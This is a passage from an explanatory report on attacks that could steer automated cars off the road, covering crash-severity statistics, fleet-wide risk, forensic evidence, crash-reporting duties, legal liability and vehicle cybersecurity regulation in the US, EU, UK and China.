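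- An automated car can leave the road through its own error. In the incident that Song and colleagues cite, Autopilot steered a Tesla off the road as another vehicle passed, with no sign of malice.

The last kind is the hardest to tell from an attack. A car may leave the same tyre marks whether it follows a badly worn line or a projected one, and its records may show only that it detected a lane. An investigator would need the camera footage, and even that might not show who put the line there.

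## Injuries, responsibility and legal duties

Data from ordinary crashes are the best available evidence of how severe the harm from an attack could be, because hitting a tree does the same damage whether a tired driver or an attacker sent the car towards it. These data cannot be used to estimate how likely an attack is.

### What happens when a car leaves its path

NHTSA's *Rural/Urban Traffic Fatalities* (2026) counts 18,348 deaths in US roadway-departure crashes in 2024, or 47% of all road deaths. The US definition covers any crash in which a vehicle crosses an edge line or the centre line, so it includes cars that drifted into oncoming traffic as well as those that left the pavement. These crashes caused 63% of road deaths in rural areas and 36% in urban areas.

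FHWA's *Roadway Departure Strategic Plan* sorts such deaths by the event that did the most harm:

| Most harmful event | Share of US roadway-departure deaths, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|
| Head-on collision | 27% |
| Rollover | 25% |
| Tree | 19% |
| Post or pole | 6% |
| Barrier | 5% |
| Other fixed object | 6% |
| Anything else | 13% |

About 85% of the head-on deaths happened on undivided roads. IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024 Collisions with fixed objects and animals* reports that crashes into fixed objects killed 7,979 people in 2024, a fifth of all US road deaths. Trees were involved in 43% of the fixed-object deaths.

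Barriers may account for far fewer deaths than trees partly because of the angle at which cars hit them. A car with a constant sideways acceleration a that has moved a distance d sideways has a sideways speed of

√(2ad)

A car travelling at 65 mph (29 m/s) and accelerating sideways at 3 m/s² reaches the outer edge of a 1.2-metre highway shoulder with a sideways speed of about 3.4 m/s, heading about 7 degrees away from the direction of the road. A barrier parallel to the road has to stop only the sideways motion, while a tree may stop the car completely, which involves about 70 times as much energy. The same steering error could therefore dent a door if the car hits a barrier or kill the occupants if it hits a tree, although a car that hits a barrier can also bounce back into traffic.

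*Facts and Figures Single vehicle crashes* (Atasayar, Donabauer and Soteropoulos, 2025) reports 6,621 deaths in single-vehicle crashes in the EU in 2023, or 36% of road deaths. This figure isn't directly comparable with the American one because it leaves out collisions with oncoming vehicles and includes motorcyclists and cyclists (car occupants made up 55%). Only 7% of the deaths were on motorways, and 57% were on rural roads. The 7% doesn't measure the risk per departure, so it offers little reassurance about lane centring, which suits motorways best.

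None of these statistics measures that risk, because they count deaths and leave out cars that came to rest safely on the grass. The people in these crashes also differ from those in a typical robotaxi. Where seat-belt use was known, about half of the passenger-vehicle occupants killed in the US in 2024 were not wearing one, and 30% of all road deaths involved a drunk driver. A belted passenger travelling at the speed limit would probably fare better than these figures suggest.

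### One car or a whole fleet

An attack on one car endangers its occupants and the people nearby. A road patch can affect more cars, but only those that pass it. An attack through a maker's servers has no such limit. If N cars run the vulnerable software, a share m of them are moving, and the attack works on a share q of those, it affects

N × m × q

cars at once. With 200,000 cars, 5% of them moving and a 10% success rate, that is 1,000 cars. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a weak attack on a fleet can do more harm than a reliable attack on one car. The emergency services would also have to deal with all the crashes at the same time.

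The NIS Cooperation Group (2026), through which EU governments coordinate on cybersecurity, lists suppliers among the top risks to connected and automated vehicles. It warns that a government or military could press a supplier to hide malicious hardware or software in its products, or to send out a harmful update. The supplier already has access to the cars, so it could bypass many of the controls that vehicle approval requires. Checking software signatures would do little to stop a harmful update signed by the supplier itself.

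The operator of a driverless fleet can react faster than a maker whose cars belong to private owners. It can stop taking bookings, keep parked cars where they are, tell moving cars to pull over, and limit the service to certain roads or speeds until it has a fix. General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, paused all its driverless cars in October 2023 after one of them dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. An operator could respond to an attack in the same way, though this incident was not one. The maker of a Level 2 car can usually only withdraw lane centring through an update and warn drivers not to use it until then.

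The ability to stop a whole fleet is also a risk, because an intruder who could send that command might leave hundreds of cars blocking traffic. The operator has to protect the command at least as well as the steering. It also has to consider what an attack has corrupted before deciding how to respond. If the cars can no longer determine their position reliably, sending them back to a depot could be more dangerous than stopping them and having staff collect them.

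### Telling an attack from a fault

To find out why an automated car left the road, investigators need to know what its sensors measured, what its software calculated from those measurements, and how the wheels moved. The stage where the error first appears narrows down the cause.

| Possible cause | What the car's records might show | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Driver steered off the road | Force on the steering wheel before the car turned | Footage of the driver, phone records |
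| Steering fault | Wheels did not follow the command | Worn or broken parts |
| Ordinary lane-detection error | Wrong lane, with worn paint or glare in the footage | Other cars make the same error there |
| Road patch or projected line | Wrong lane, with an unusual marking in the footage | Residue on the road, or witnesses |
| False satellite signal | Satellite position drifts away from the car's measured motion | Other receivers nearby were also wrong |
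| Intruder on the CAN bus | A steering command that the driving software did not issue | Traces in the gateway or the maker's servers |

Conventional crash recorders save too little data to investigate these attacks. They typically keep about five seconds of data, such as speed, braking and steering, and no camera images. That would miss the start of a slow satellite-spoofing attack like FusionRipper. Investigators would need at least a minute of sensor data, the position estimate and its uncertainty, any readings the positioning filter rejected, the messages on the car's networks, and the exact software version. They would also need to copy all this before an update or an intruder could erase it.

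One suspicious trace is rarely enough, because attacks are presumably much rarer than malfunctions. Investigators can weigh the evidence with Bayes' rule:

odds of an attack = odds before the evidence × strength of the evidence

If one departure in 100,000 is malicious, and a certain trace is 1,000 times as likely after an attack as after a malfunction, then a departure that leaves this trace has only about a 1% chance of being malicious. A second, independent trace of the same strength would raise the probability to about 91%. The rate of one in 100,000 is invented because nobody knows the true rate, but any low rate leads to a similar conclusion.

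Investigators also often depend on the manufacturer to extract and interpret the data. The manufacturer has an interest in the result, because an outside attack may reflect better on it than a defect in its own software. New UN rules for driverless systems should help. According to ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, the rules' provisions on monitoring and data storage should give public bodies much more consistent access to data.

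### Which crashes companies must report

In the US, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named companies to report certain crashes if the automated system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. They have five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or set off an airbag. For driverless vehicles, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needed towing. Companies must report less serious driverless crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car was the only vehicle involved or hit something. A company that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

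If a robotaxi slides into a ditch and needs a tow truck, the company must report the crash within five days, even if nobody is hurt and no airbag goes off. The company does not have to report the same crash if the car is Level 2. No report is required for either kind of car if it leaves its lane without hitting anything, so the data would miss many failed attacks.

The order does not separately require companies to report suspected tampering. A company could mention tampering in its written account of the crash, but it can ask NHTSA to keep that account confidential. A large database of crashes could therefore contain an attack that nobody outside the company would recognise.

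UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity, requires makers to report the results of their security monitoring at least once a year, including new attacks, whether or not anyone crashed. Their vehicles must also be able to record data for analysing attempted and successful attacks. German law goes further for Level 4 vehicles, requiring makers to tell the authorities immediately if they discover that someone has manipulated a vehicle's electronics.

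### Who may be responsible

The attacker is the most obvious person to blame, and can commit a crime without hacking a computer. In England and Wales, the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to intentionally put something on a road, or interfere with a vehicle, where the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. Germany's criminal code punishes dangerous interference with road traffic. Both laws could cover a road patch. US computer-crime law applies more clearly to hacking a vehicle than to painting a line on the road, but charges such as assault or homicide don't require the use of a computer. The police may never find the attacker, or the attacker may have no money, so injured people will often have to claim against someone else.

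In the EU, the manufacturer may be liable. A new product liability directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they were not careless. Courts must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product is defective. A manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the victim merely because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm. It may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that would be hard to argue if researchers had published the weakness years earlier.

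A robotaxi operator may also be liable. In Germany, the keeper of a vehicle generally has to compensate people injured by its operation, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. The law makes an exception for force majeure, and a court might have to decide whether an attack qualifies.

In Great Britain, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while lawfully driving itself, the insurer first pays the victims and can then claim against whoever was responsible. The insurer may limit what it owes an insured person who failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The Act counts a vehicle as driving itself only if no individual is controlling it, so an insurer might argue that the Act does not cover a car steered remotely by an intruder. That argument would be much weaker if the attacker used a road patch,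 because the car's own software would still be choosing the path.

In the US, liability depends mostly on state law. A deliberate crime by a third party can break the legal link between a company's mistake and the injury, but usually not if the crime was foreseeable. Published research weakens that defence, since a maker that has received a detailed warning can't easily call the attack unforeseeable. Owners may struggle to sue before anyone is hurt. In 2022, a federal appeals court rejected a lawsuit by Jeep owners over a hacking flaw because they had not backed up their claim of a loss.

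A Level 2 driver remains responsible for supervising the car in all three places, but is not liable for every failure. A driver is hard to blame for a swerve too quick to correct, but one who looked at a phone while the car drifted for ten seconds probably shares the blame. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash with Autopilot engaged, although the driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. That crash did not involve an attack, but a court could divide the blame for an attack in a similar way.

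The hardest disputes will probably be about whether a car that can be fooled is defective. Makers can argue that no sensor resists every deception, and that false signs and bright lights can fool people too. Victims can reply that a human would have ignored a dirty patch on the road. The victim's case is strongest when the maker knew about the weakness and could have fixed it at a reasonable cost without making the car less safe in normal driving. Several defences that researchers have tested against road patches would make normal driving less safe.

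### What the security rules demand

Regulation 155 applies to the whole life of a vehicle type. A maker first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, meaning its procedures for finding risks, testing cars, watching for attacks and responding to them. The certificate lasts up to three years. Each vehicle type then needs its own approval, for which the maker must assess the risks, including those from suppliers, and show that it has dealt with them. The authority tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks. The guidelines of the Italian Type Approval Authority (2022) describe an on-site audit of the company, a table matching the maker's evidence to each requirement, and a technical assessment of the vehicle.

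UN Regulation 156 sets similar requirements for software updates. The manufacturer must protect updates from tampering, record which software each vehicle has, and check whether a change affects anything the authorities have already approved. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

Many manufacturers use the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 to meet Regulation 155. Engineers list what needs protection, describe how someone could attack it, and rate the possible harm and the feasibility of each attack. Feasibility can depend on the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attacker needs. The engineers then decide whether to remove, reduce, share or accept each risk. An attack like the one on the Nissan Leaf might get a low feasibility rating at first, but the rating should rise once someone publishes the method.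 The standard's safety scale describes injuries to individuals, so a manufacturer has to consider separately how many cars share the flaw.

Both the regulation and the standard mostly require a sound process. Neither limits how far a car may move sideways under attack, so an approved car may not have passed a test with a road patch or a false satellite signal.

### Attacks that break into nothing

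It is less clear whether Regulation 155 covers attacks that change only the road. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection "from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". On a narrow reading, a painted line is not a cyber threat, because the camera and computer work normally. A broader reading is possible because the regulation defines a threat as any potential cause of an unwanted incident that may do harm. Makers must also assess "any other relevant risk" besides the threats on the regulation's list.

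That list supports the broader reading. It includes false satellite messages and interference with sensors, neither of which requires a break-in. Its last entry includes manipulating the information that a sensor collects, such as by using a magnet on a gearbox sensor. No entry mentions altered road markings or signs, but they also deceive sensors, so it would be odd to exclude them when the magnet is covered.

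The listed remedies are a poorer fit. The remedy for false messages is to verify that each one is authentic, but paint has no digital signature to check. Where a listed remedy is unsuitable, the manufacturer must find another appropriate one, which for lane detection might be comparing the detected lanes with a map. There has been disagreement about how to apply the examples even to radio signals. According to SAE International's *UN R155* (2023), SAE's expert told regulators that cryptographic authentication may be a good solution to spoofing, but that some interpretations of the list could restrict vehicle design.

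So a regulator could reasonably require makers to assess road patches, but a maker could dispute this until the text is clearer. General safety rules partly fill the gap. Another standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but misjudge a situation. A strange road mark that can steer a car out of its lane is a safety problem for the maker, even if nobody put it there on purpose.

### The rules in 2026

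Regulation 155 has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024, and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance* by the vehicle security company VicOne. A UK proposal from April, *UN R155* (2026), would revise the regulation's list of threats to cover risks related to operators.

UN regulators approved global rules for driverless systems in June 2026, but the rules are not yet binding (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The draft regulation will count as adopted unless countries object within six months, so it cannot take effect before early 2027 (United Nations, 2026). A parallel text, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), is also meant for countries outside the UN approval system, including the US and China. Its requirements for manufacturers include a safety management system.

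Britain is also preparing its own rules under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to bring fully into force in the second half of 2027. A company will be responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives itself, and the person in the driving seat will be immune from prosecution for most driving offences while it does.

The US has no equivalent of Regulation 155. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and federal guidance on vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary. NHTSA can act against a safety defect after sale, as the Jeep recall showed. Its powers extend beyond carmakers, and it is investigating comma.ai, which sells a driver-assistance device for other companies' cars. The crashes under investigation, which involved comma.ai's openpilot software, killed three people and injured 11 others, according to Lambert.

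New US rules are at an early stage. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the government is developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. For one planned rule, listed by the Office of Management and Budget, the government would first ask the public how to test driving skills objectively and repeatably. The US has moved faster to restrict suppliers. A Commerce Department rule from January 2025 bars the sale of vehicles with certain connectivity or automated-driving software linked to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. The ban addresses the risk of a supplier acting under government pressure, but not attacks by outsiders, such as those using a projector.

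China has mandatory standards for vehicle cybersecurity, for software updates and for data recording in automated vehicles, which took effect for new vehicle types on 1 January 2026. The cybersecurity standard, GB 44495, includes specific test methods as well as requirements for the maker's management system, so it leaves less to each maker's risk assessment than Regulation 155 does.
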